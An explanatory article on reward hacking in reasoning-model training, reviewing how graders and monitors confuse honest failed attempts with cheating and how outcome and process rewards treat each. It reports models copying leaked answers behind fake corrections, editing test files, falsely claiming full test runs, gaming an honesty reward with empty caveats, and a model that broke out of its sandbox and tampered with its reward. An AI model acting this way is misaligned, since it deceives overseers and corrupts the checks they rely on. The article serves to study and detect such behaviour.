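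The fall in hacks may be smaller than it looks. The judge that measured it misses many shortcuts that resemble derivations, and under the strictest instruction the model is supposed to write text that looks like a derivation, so some of the remaining hacks may have become harder to spot.

### Why honest work and cheating look alike

Legitimacy is hard to judge partly because it depends on the role a technique plays, which a judge can misread. The early judge mislabeled complete case-by-case arguments as brute-force guessing, standard approximations as attempts to replace the problem with an easier one, and honest errors as fabrication.

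The judge also made the opposite error, accepting recalled answers when the surrounding prose read like analysis and crediting claims of checks that never took place. Ren and colleagues conclude that the judge graded whether the text looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had done the crucial work. Looking for mistakes instead doesn't solve the problem, since a checker that searched for wrong steps flagged 53% of the honest solutions it read.

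Graders also confuse the two because models often cheat just after an honest attempt has failed. Ren and colleagues describe a physics problem in which a model was supposed to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope from the law of elasticity. It got stuck on the tension in the rope, wrote "Given time constraints, let's recall known fact" and produced a parabola from memory, followed by a two-line justification. The answer was right. Everything before the quoted line was an honest failed attempt, and the model could have followed it with another honest attempt.

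Similarly, agents often look for other ways to complete a challenge when the intended way is impossible, as Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic therefore asks outside evaluators to confirm that each task can be solved before they run it.

Phrases such as "this isn't working" should therefore predict cheating better than chance, and a grader could learn to treat them as evidence of it. Ren and colleagues' figures suggest that this would be a mistake. Among attempts that didn't end in a correct and clean answer, the judge classed 24% of Gemini's as hacks and 64% of those by GPT-4.1, a much weaker model. The rest were wrong answers in which the judge found no shortcut. If a grader had flagged hacks and wrong answers alike, about three quarters of its flags on Gemini would have been for honest failures.

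### Corrections that correct nothing

One might expect a grader to recognise honest search by its corrections, because a solver who admits a mistake and fixes it seems to be working in good faith. But a model can write the words of a correction without correcting anything. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"), tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. Like many such models, it often finds one solution and then goes on to write alternatives. The researchers inserted a prompt signalling an error that the model had made early in its reasoning and sorted the responses into three types:

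| Response | During the first solution | During later solutions |
|---|---|---|
| True correction: the model finds the error and repairs it | 67.1% | about 5% |
| Fake correction: the model edits the text but goes on using the faulty logic | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| Refusal: the model denies the error or leaves it in place | 0.5% | 31.1% |

Even in the first solution, where the model did best, almost a third of the responses were fake corrections. A grader that rewarded phrases like "wait, I made a mistake" would often reward responses that still contained the error. But a fake correction is weak evidence of cheating, because a small model may try to repair its reasoning and fail. The experiment also used errors that the researchers had pointed out, and the model may respond differently to errors it notices itself.

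*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied what models do without such prompting. The researchers collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked each point where the reasoning reached a candidate answer, and human checkers agreed with about 94% of the marks they reviewed. Kang and colleagues call the text between consecutive candidate answers a reflection. More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer or stayed correct, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%.

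The other reflections may still have been genuine. A genuine check of a correct answer should confirm it, and the first answers were already correct between 62% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. The definition of reflection also excludes everything before the first candidate answer, where most refuted guesses and abandoned lemmas would appear. The figures do suggest that a grader can't judge good faith by the amount of checking, since reflections took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

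Some corrections are part of the cheating. Wang and colleagues hid correct answers in prompts as problem ID numbers. In one example, a model had to count the irregular triangles formed by the corners of a cube. There are 56 triangles, of which 8 are equilateral and 24 are isosceles, which leaves 24 irregular ones. The model's own calculation ended at −20. It wrote that this was clearly incorrect and that it had re-evaluated the problem, then gave the ID number, 24, as its answer. Without the ID number, the model answered 48 and corrected nothing. The response with the leaked answer looks more like honest search than the one without it, because it contains a rejected result and a change of mind.

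### Cutting the reasoning short

No reader could have found the leaked answer in that text, because the model never mentioned using it. The detector that Wang and colleagues built, TRACE, looks instead at how early in its reasoning the model could already have earned the reward. It works in four steps:

1. Take a finished chain of thought and cut it off at several points along its length.
2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately. For mathematics problems, sample five answers.
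3. Score the answers with the reward used in training, including its loophole, and take the average.
4. Plot this average against the share of the reasoning that was kept, and measure the area under the curve.

A model that copies a leaked answer can earn the reward wherever its reasoning is cut off, so the area under the reward curve is close to 1. If an honest solver finds the answer 80% of the way through, the reward is near zero until then and the area is about 0.2. Wang and colleagues flag a response if its area is higher than the same model's average before training, assuming that the model did not cheat at that stage.

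One test compared TRACE with a text monitor, a language model that reads the whole chain of thought, on a small model that had trained on problems with leaked answers. The test used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hacks caught and has a maximum of 1. In mathematics, TRACE scored close to 1.0, while the text monitor levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the text monitor less than 0.1.

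The text monitor in the mathematics test relied mostly on logical errors to detect hacking. Honest failed branches often contain such errors too, so they are a poor way to tell honest failure from cheating. In TRACE, by contrast, dead ends lower the score because each wrong turn before the answer delays the reward. An attempt that never finds the answer scores close to zero. TRACE is therefore unlikely to flag an honest failure, but it will also miss most failed cheats. Its false alarms should fall on honest solvers who succeed early.

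A solver might write "perhaps it's 24" after a tenth of its reasoning, happen to be right and spend the rest of the text proving it. If TRACE cuts the text just after the guess, the model will probably answer 24. A different experiment supports this. Kang and colleagues cut off correct rollouts at a candidate answer and let the model finish, and fewer than 0.5% then ended with a different answer. The lucky solver's curve would rise at 10% and stay high, giving an area of about 0.9, close to that of a model that copied the answer. A lucky guess that appears in only one of the forced answers affects the area much less, because TRACE averages over many of them.

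That flag is a mistake if the solver goes on to prove the answer, but not if it only checks that 24 fits some of the conditions. TRACE can't distinguish between these cases, so someone has to read the rest of the reasoning.

Even without a lucky guess, an honest solver can look suspicious if it finds the answer early and then checks it. Kang and colleagues found that on an easier set of mathematics problems, Magistral Small, a model by the French company Mistral, reached its first candidate answer after an average of 3,547 tokens and then wrote another 5,936. Since 94% of these first answers were correct, the model typically had the right answer about 37% of the way through, which would give a TRACE score of roughly 0.6. On a harder competition, it reached its first answer about 69% of the way through. A correct one there would score roughly 0.3, so the same honest checking would look about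 twice as suspicious on the easier problems.

Wang and colleagues recognise that such "overthinking" inflates the score, and that TRACE is unsuitable for tasks where the model can guess, such as multiple-choice questions. They propose measuring the inflation on problems known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold, but they have not tested this. Their near-perfect result in mathematics came from responses of at most 1,024 tokens, which left little room for long checks after the first answer. The threshold is another problem because it is an average, so some of the untrained model's honest responses must lie above it.

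TRACE may be more reliable for groups of rollouts than for single ones. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them, and the model correctly identified the ID numbers as the loophole. Lucky guesses should be scattered across many kinds of problem, whereas leaked answers affect every problem from the same source. A developer who finds such a cluster can fix the problems without deciding whether any particular response was a cheat.

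### Real problems dismissed as false alarms

Anthropic ran into similar difficulties with its training environments in 2026. An environment is a task plus the tools the model can use and the program that gives the reward. Automated reviewers looked for environments where the model could earn the reward by cheating, and people then decided whether each flag was justified. By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than this system could check them.

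In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration, and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training too long.

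Anthropic doesn't say why the reviewers did this or how many of the monitors' flags were wrong. One possible reason is that most flags may be false alarms. If only 16% of flags are right, a reviewer who dismisses every flag is correct 84% of the time but lets through every problem the monitor found. People who see many false alarms may well start to expect them. In response, Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the people who build the environments to make the monitors more precise.

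Dismissing a justified flag can be harmful. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox (the closed-off system it was supposed to stay in) and attack other simulated systems, and it would tamper with its own reward.

A grader can also mistake cheating for honesty. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. One reward was meant to encourage honesty, and the model kept exploiting it by piling on disclaimers and caveats. In the date-parser example, "I ran only the three failing tests" is a useful caveat because the developer can then run the others. "Some tests may not have been run, and further checks may be needed" is true of almost any job, so an agent could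 add it to every report and look careful without telling the developer anything. To tell useful caveats from empty ones, a grader would have to compare them with the command log and see whether they change when the work does.

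## Does rewarding only the final result punish honest dead ends?

An outcome reward needs no grader to read the reasoning, so no grader can mistake an honest guess for cheating. It can still discourage honest guesses, because every step of an attempt gets the same reward. *Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on such rewards, compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024.

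### How GRPO works

1. The model makes a group of *G* attempts at one task, often eight.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward *r*, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The algorithm computes each attempt's *advantage*, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average: *A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
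4. Every token in the attempt gets that advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The algorithm limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and it often adds a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. Then it starts again with new attempts.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two successes add up to +3.46 and the six failures to −3.46.

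Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, simplify the formula for a group with *n* successes. A success gets √((*G* − *n*)/*n*) and a failure gets −√(*n*/(*G* − *n*)). For eight attempts, this gives:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
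| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

GRPO penalizes a failed attempt most when nearly all the other attempts at the same problem succeeded. On a hard task, where honest dead ends are most common, each failure gets only a small penalty, and if every attempt fails, none is penalized. Groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail are very common. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, made eight attempts at each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other produced both successes and failures.

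### One result for every step

Suppose the task is to repair a date parser, and two of eight attempts earn the reward. In one, the agent guesses that time zones are causing the bug, tests the guess, drops it, and then finds that the day and month are swapped. In the other, the agent edits the test file, and the developer scores the work with the edited file. Every token in both attempts gets +1.73, including the wrong guess in the first and the plan to cheat in the second.

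In one of the six failures, the agent discovers that other parts of the project rely on the old parser's odd behaviour, but then runs out of time. The tokens for that finding get −0.58, the same as those of an agent that learned nothing.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves from the formula that the advantage can't vary within an attempt when the reward depends only on the result. If a single step in the middle solved the problem, the filler around it gets the same credit. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out one exception: when several attempts begin with the same tokens, the shared opening gets the advantages of all of them. If one success and three failures in the example start with the same sentence, their advantages cancel out on that sentence. Long chains of thought usually diverge early, though, so most of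 the text gets only the advantage of its own attempt.

*InT* (2026) located the first mistake in failed attempts and found that many correct steps often came before it.

### When honest search comes out ahead

A dead end that gets +1.73 in one attempt may get −0.58 in the next, so what matters is the total. Abdulsalam and colleagues work this out for any feature of an attempt, such as a habit or a type of step. If *k*<sup>+</sup> of the *n* successes and *k*<sup>−</sup> of the *G* − *n* failures contain the feature, the total push on it has the same sign as

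*k*<sup>+</sup>/*n* − *k*<sup>−</sup>/(*G* − *n*).

GRPO therefore strengthens a feature that is more common among successes than among failures. If the habit of testing a guess before acting on it appears in both successes and in three of the six failures, the difference is 2/2 − 3/6 = +0.5, and GRPO strengthens the habit even though three of the five attempts that contained it failed. If the habit appears in one success and five failures, the difference is 1/2 − 5/6 ≈ −0.33, and GRPO weakens it.

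Training reinforces a habit when attempts that use it succeed more often than the group average, here 25%. Honest search can fail most of the time and still be reinforced, if it fails less often than the model's other approaches to the same problem. Training neither reinforces nor discourages a habit that appears in all eight attempts.

This protects the habit of testing guesses more than any particular guess. If agents that first suspect time zones tend to run out of time, GRPO will make that guess rarer. Most developers would want this, since the model is learning where the fault is likely to be.

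The protection is also weak for rare ideas. If a clever lemma appears in one attempt out of a thousand and that attempt fails because of an arithmetic slip, the lemma gets a negative advantage that no success offsets. The advantage would average out fairly over many uses of the lemma, but the model may not produce it often enough for that to happen.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, apply a similar argument to bad actions. If an agent takes an action with probability *q*, and the action adds *r* to the risk of failure, the action's expected advantage is −*q*(1 − *q*)*r* before dividing by the standard deviation. This is negative, so training should remove the action. The pressure against the action is greatest at *q* = 0.5. It fades as *q* approaches 1 because few attempts without the action remain for comparison.

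In practice, training can still reinforce bad actions. Liu and colleagues found that agents repeated earlier actions more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, yet training made the agents more confident in some of these repetitions. They think this happens because an agent's steps look so alike that rewarding a good action also raises the probability of a similar bad one.

### Does penalizing failures narrow the search?

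Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that a model trained only on its wrong answers explored more than one trained only on its correct answers. This is evidence against the idea that negative advantages discourage exploration. Both versions started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and trained on 7,500 competition problems. The researchers measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A high pass@256 requires a varied search, because repeating the same approach 256 times adds little.

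| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Rewards for correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties for wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |

On MATH, a standard set of test problems, training with penalties alone raised single-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO did and left pass@256 unchanged. Training with rewards alone cut pass@256 by 5.7 percentage points. The differences on AIME 2025, a harder competition, are in the same direction but less certain, because it has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

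Penalizing a failed attempt makes the model more likely to try the alternatives, especially those to which it already gave higher probabilities. Before choosing a token, the model gives every possible token a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model picks the first and fails. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the penalty lowers the first token's score in proportion to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and raises the other two scores in proportion to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. A reward does the reverse and takes probability away from every alternative, including other correct approaches.

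Penalties also have little effect on ordinary language. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.99, as it might for a common connecting word, a penalty lowers that probability by an amount proportional to only 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01.

Mu and colleagues got similar results with two other models. The larger one, with 7 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 55.3% on the 2024 AIME competition before training. This fell to 49.2% after training on successes alone, but only to 54.9% after training on failures alone. The smaller model averaged 49.0% over ten tests after three rounds of training on failures alone, compared with 47.5% after standard GRPO.

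Zhu and colleagues also report that penalties preserved entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens. This is weaker evidence than pass@*k*. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) notes that entropy can be high either because a model has several sound approaches to a problem or because it makes many kinds of mistake, and *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) finds that training can go well or badly at high entropy. Even pass@*k* counts only solved problems, and none of these experiments counted refuted guesses or abandoned lemmas, so the evidence that penalties preserved honest search is indirect.

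Abdulsalam and colleagues examined the reasoning steps of a small model they trained from scratch on a puzzle. In the puzzle, each letter stands for one or more strings of letters, and the model has to replace strings with letters until only one letter is left. It can write at most 256 tokens, so on harder puzzles it has to combine several replacements into one step. Some of these shortcuts are valid and others break the rules of the puzzle. The reward depends only on the format and the last letter, but the researchers could check every step.

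In one experiment, researchers compared GRPO with a method that imitates the model's successful attempts and discards the failures. Imitation improved faster at first and then levelled off. It produced many rule-breaking shortcuts, while GRPO produced few and found more valid shortcuts. The imitating model also tried plenty of shortcuts, so the amount of exploration doesn't explain the difference. A successful attempt may contain an invalid step that did no harm, and imitation reinforces that step along with the rest. GRPO also trains on the failures, where invalid steps are more common, and so makes them less likely.

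The finding also held for a larger model, Qwen3-4B, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty that required shortcuts, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The starting model solved few of them in 1,024 attempts. Every step in the trained model's successful solutions was valid.

### Useful steps inside failed attempts

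The case against negative advantages is stronger for agents that work in many steps. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times. An agent might correctly identify the director of a film, then misread the director's birthplace and give the wrong answer. GRPO gives the correct step the same negative advantage as the mistaken one.

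To estimate how often this happens, Wu and colleagues counted a step in a failed attempt as probably correct if successful attempts at the same question had found all the documents its search found. By this measure, 43.97% of the intermediate steps that got a negative advantage during Qwen2.5-7B's training were probably correct. The measure seems reasonable, as human reviewers judged 89 of 100 such steps helpful.

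Training didn't necessarily discourage 44% of the useful steps overall. A step counts as probably correct only because successful attempts found the same documents, and the searches in those attempts got a positive advantage. This partly offsets the negative advantage from failed attempts, and the net effect may be positive. *TAPO* (2026), which studies a similar problem in agents that search with text and images, argues that a step's true value depends on how often it leads to success as well as failure. A failed attempt provides evidence only of failure, so evidence of success has to come from similar steps in other attempts. A group with only a few attempts may not include any similar steps.

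The better evidence of harm is that weakening the penalties improved results. Wu and colleagues reduced each step's negative advantage in proportion to the share of its retrieved documents that successful attempts had also found. If all of them matched, the step got no penalty, unless it largely repeated an earlier search. The average score on seven sets of questions rose from 52.6 to 56.3 out of 100, and the agents made more valid searches.

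Part of the gain may come from milder penalties in general. When the researchers halved every negative advantage on intermediate steps, whether or not the step was useful, the score was 55.1, compared with 56.7 for their full method.

Negative advantages also seemed to make training unstable. With standard GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's performance collapsed after 58 of 205 training steps, and its output later turned into garbled text. Wu and colleagues link this to negative advantages outweighing positive ones for most of the training. This can happen even though the advantages in a group cancel out across attempts, because they don't necessarily cancel out across tokens. In versions of GRPO that weight all tokens equally, failures three times as long as successes get three times as much total weight. *InT* cites earlier work in which failed attempts ran 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful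 ones.

This appears to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that a model can train on penalties alone, but the tasks differ. Their model solved each problem in one continuous text, whereas a search agent has to handle new documents at every turn, which Wu and colleagues think makes it more prone to collapse. The two studies agree about rewards. When Wu and colleagues made positive advantages outweigh negative ones, training became stable, but the agent explored less and scored lower.

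Giving failed attempts partial credit can also protect sound work. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups in which every attempt failed, which standard GRPO ignores. A judge model compares each attempt with a reference solution to find the first real error. If the error is in the fourth of five steps, three-fifths of the attempt counts as correct, and it gets a higher reward than an attempt that went wrong at the start. GRPO then compares these rewards as usual, so the best failed attempts can get a positive advantage.

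Partial credit beat standard GRPO for all five models that Chen and colleagues trained, averaged over nine sets of mathematics problems, but the gains were small. The average rose from 63.7% to between 64.9% and 66.2% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, depending on the judge, and by 0.7 to 1.0 points for the other four. Some results got worse. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 4.0 points on Chinese graduate entrance questions but lost 3.8 on AIME 2025. Chen and colleagues say the method works best when failures contain useful partial progress and adds little when they are short, noisy or wrong from the start. The judge must also avoid treating a refuted guess as the first error, which is a general difficulty with scoring individual steps.

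### Are plausible failures worth learning from?

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, asked whether some wrong solutions teach a model more than others. They trained a separate model to write solutions that look convincing but reach the wrong answer. They then took models already trained with GRPO and trained them further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred texts were each model's own correct solutions, and the rejected texts were the convincing failures.

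| Model | GRPO only | With ordinary failures | With convincing failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Convincing failures raised average scores across seven sets of questions by 0.24 to 0.55 points, while ordinary failures lowered every model's average. The paper's summary gives an improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning. That figure matches the Qwen 7B model's lead over a version that had also learned to imitate wrong solutions, but the model's lead over GRPO alone is only 0.46 points.

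Di and colleagues attribute the gain to the kind of mistake in the convincing failures. Ordinary failures mostly had obvious logical errors, while the convincing ones applied a wrong fact or theorem in an otherwise coherent argument. The model therefore had to learn which facts were right, not just how to avoid messy reasoning.

However, each of these texts presents a wrong answer as correct, and its author had been rewarded for making it persuasive, so they aren't honest dead ends. The experiment supports training against false conclusions that look sound. It doesn't show what would happen if the rejected texts were searches in which a model tried a plausible idea, refuted it and ran out of time.

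### Cheats that the reward doesn't detect

The averages protect honest search only if honest attempts succeed more often than the alternatives. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) states the condition as a theorem about sound and flawed reasoning. If a share *p* of attempts reason soundly and succeed with probability α, and the others succeed with probability β, then in a large group the average advantage of sound reasoning is

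(1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is positive when α is greater than β. In mathematics this is usually a safe assumption, because a sound derivation is more likely to reach the right answer than a flawed one.

The same formula works for honest and cheating attempts, but there the assumption can easily fail. Suppose that honest attempts at the date parser succeed 25% of the time and that editing the test file always earns the reward. Then α is 0.25 and β is 1. The advantages change as cheating spreads:

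| Share of attempts that cheat | Any success, honest or not | Honest failure | Average honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 10% | +1.44 | −0.69 | −0.16 |
| 50% | +0.77 | −1.29 | −0.77 |
| 90% | +0.28 | −3.51 | −2.56 |

When only the outcome is rewarded and any attempts succeed through undetected cheating, the average honest attempt gets a negative advantage, and honest failures get the lowest. The cheats raise the group's mean reward, so the same dead end that gets an advantage of −0.58 when no attempts cheat gets −1.29 when half of them do.

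Comparing more attempts doesn't help, because editing the tests really does earn more reward. If the developer scores the work with a clean copy of the tests, honest attempts do better on average than cheating ones. With 10% of attempts cheating and none of the cheats working, a cheating attempt gets −0.54 and the average honest attempt gets +0.06.

Rewarding only the final result can therefore discourage a cheat without detecting it, as long as the cheat rarely works. That probably explains why GRPO suppressed rule-breaking steps in the letter puzzle even though the reward didn't check for them. Such a reward would also discourage the shortcuts that Ren and colleagues found in GPT-4.1's science answers, which rarely earned credit, if other attempts at the same questions did better.

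The false report of a full test run is different because it doesn't affect the agent's chance of reward. If agents made the claim equally often in successful and failed attempts, the updates encouraging it and discouraging it would cancel out. But an agent is probably more likely to write that everything passed when the tests it did run had passed. The claim would then be more common in successful attempts, and GRPO would reinforce it.

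Undetected failures are common. *FAPO* (2025) cites studies in which up to half of the correct answers came from unreliable reasoning, such as guessing or skipping steps. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) tested programs that two Qwen models wrote before training. Of the programs that passed the public tests supplied with each task, 20% to 67% were wrong, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Many of these would have been honest programs with a bug that the tests missed, but GRPO rewards them the same as cheats.

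A failed test, by contrast, proves that the program is wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore trained only on failures. They used passes only to set the strength of the penalty, which was greater when more of the group had passed and zero when none had. Averaged over five sets of programming, logic and mathematics tasks, the smaller model solved 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts and the larger one solved 52.1%, compared with 48.9% and 48.3% when trained with GRPO.

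Penalizing failures without rewarding successes removes the direct reward for an undetected cheat, but it still penalizes honest failures and not successful cheats. According to Zhu and colleagues' analysis, when a penalty makes a failed approach less likely, the probability shifts to alternatives that the model was already fairly likely to produce. If editing the test file is one of them, it will still become more likely.

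## Can step-by-step scoring spare a wrong step that is later corrected?

A process reward model could in principle penalize a false claim without penalizing an honest wrong guess in the same attempt, which an outcome reward can't do. Whether it does depends on the labels it learns from and on how training uses its scores.

### How human labellers marked dead ends

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained an early process reward model on human judgments. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, one step to a line. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 of these solutions, and another version of GPT-4 was trained as the reward model to predict the label at the end of each step. When choosing solutions to label, the researchers favoured those that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong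 answer, because it must have misjudged at least one step in each.

Labellers could mark a step in three ways:

- Positive: the step is correct and reasonable, and it moves toward the solution.
- Neutral: the step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress.
- Negative: the step is wrong or unreasonable.

A sound calculation that made no progress was therefore labeled neutral, and the researchers could decide later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad. A wrong step was labeled negative even if it had been sensible to try, because the labels had no separate category for such steps.

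Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. This method heavily penalizes a wrong step, even if it is later corrected. If five steps score 0.95 and one wrong step, later corrected, scores 0.05, the solution gets 0.95<sup>5</sup> × 0.05 ≈ 0.04. A solution with six doubtful steps at 0.7 each gets 0.12, so it ranks higher even if its answer is wrong.

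The scorer was still very good at picking solutions. Choosing the highest-scoring solution from a large set gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent school and competition exams, this method reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained only on final answers. But the model that wrote the solutions never trained on these scores, so the results don't show how training on step scores affects a model's search for solutions.

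Labelling also stopped at the first wrong step, partly to save the labellers' time and partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. This lost little in 2023, when models rarely recovered from a mistake. Later researchers often went further and treated every step after the first error as wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason: later steps inherit the error, so it makes little sense to ask whether each is correct by itself. This reason no longer applies once the model retracts the error.

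### Three ways to label the same solution

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 60 that are divisible by 4 or 6. It makes a mistake at step 2, retracts it at step 4 and reaches the right answer, 20. The last column gives invented results for eight continuations sampled from each point.

| Step | First error | Propagation and cessation | Continuations that reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
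| 1. There are 60/4 = 15 multiples of 4 and 60/6 = 10 multiples of 6. | Right | Right | 7 of 8 |
| 2. A number divisible by both must be a multiple of 4 × 6 = 24, and there are two of those. | Wrong | Wrong | 5 of 8 |
| 3. The total is 15 + 10 − 2 = 23. | Wrong | Wrong | 4 of 8 |
| 4. But 12 is divisible by both and isn't a multiple of 24, so step 2 is wrong. | Wrong | Right | 7 of 8 |
| 5. The numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 12, and there are five. | Wrong | Right | 8 of 8 |
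| 6. The total is 15 + 10 − 5 = 20. | Wrong | Right | 8 of 8 |

The first-error convention labels the retraction as wrong, along with the correct answer that follows from it. A scorer trained on such labels learns to give low scores to any text that comes after a mistake, including the text that corrects it.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the rules in the next column. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is also labeled wrong. Under *error cessation*, a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is labeled right. These labels match a careful reader's judgment of each step, but someone has to read the solution to apply them.

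Sampled continuations need no reader. A model continues the solution *K* times from step *t*, and a program checks the final answers. The soft label is the share that are right:

*ŷ*<sub>t</sub> = (number of continuations from step *t* that reach the right answer) / *K*.

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. In the example, every step, including the two wrong ones, gets a hard label of 1 because some continuations correct the mistake and reach the right answer.

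A wrong step can pass as right even if the model usually fails to recover from it. If only a fifth of the continuations from step 2 reach the right answer, the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 83%. The opposite error occurs on hard problems, where a sound step gets a 0 if all eight continuations fail. If the model succeeds only 5% of the time after a sound step, the chance of this is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66%. Sampling more continuations makes sound steps less likely to get a 0 but makes wrong steps more likely to pass as right.

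In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) show both errors in a scorer they trained on hard labels. It gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37, and only 40.3 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3. Hard labels matched human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations.

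The labels also depend on which model continues the solution. Yang and colleagues had two models continue the same 1,000 solutions and found that only 79% of the steps got the same label from both. Agreement was lower on longer solutions, which are the most likely to contain dead ends.

Scoring a step by sampling continuations from it doesn't penalize the corrected mistake, but it wouldn't penalize the mistake if the model had never corrected it either. The score measures whether the model can still succeed from that point, not whether the last step was right.

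### When scorers reject corrected solutions

Yang and colleagues tested three publicly available scorers on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. Every step was right in the first set, while each solution in the second contained a mistake that the model later corrected. The scorers had to recognise that the solutions were correct.

| Scorer | No mistakes | Corrected mistake |
|---|---|---|
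| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

MathShepherd rejected almost three-quarters of the solutions with a corrected mistake. Part of the drop may have other causes, since solutions that need correcting are probably longer and come from harder problems. Yang and colleagues blame the training data, which contained few of the corrections that reasoning models now make. That would also explain why MathShepherd did worst. It learned from sampled continuations, which tend to produce lenient labels, but such labels don't help if the scorer has seldom seen a correction.

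To supply the missing examples, Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model label solutions using the propagation and cessation rules. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of the labels from OpenAI's o1, but only 72.6% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% of those from GPT-4o. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer on 1.7 million samples.

The new scorer identified 81% of the correct steps in a test set, and 85% of the steps it accepted were correct. MathShepherd identified only 38% of the correct steps. A scorer trained on labels from Lightman and colleagues was too lenient. It identified 96% of the correct steps, but only 64% of the steps it accepted were correct. When the new scorer chose among 64 solutions to each problem in a standard set, 81.6% of its choices were correct, compared with 77.8% for the best of the other scorers.

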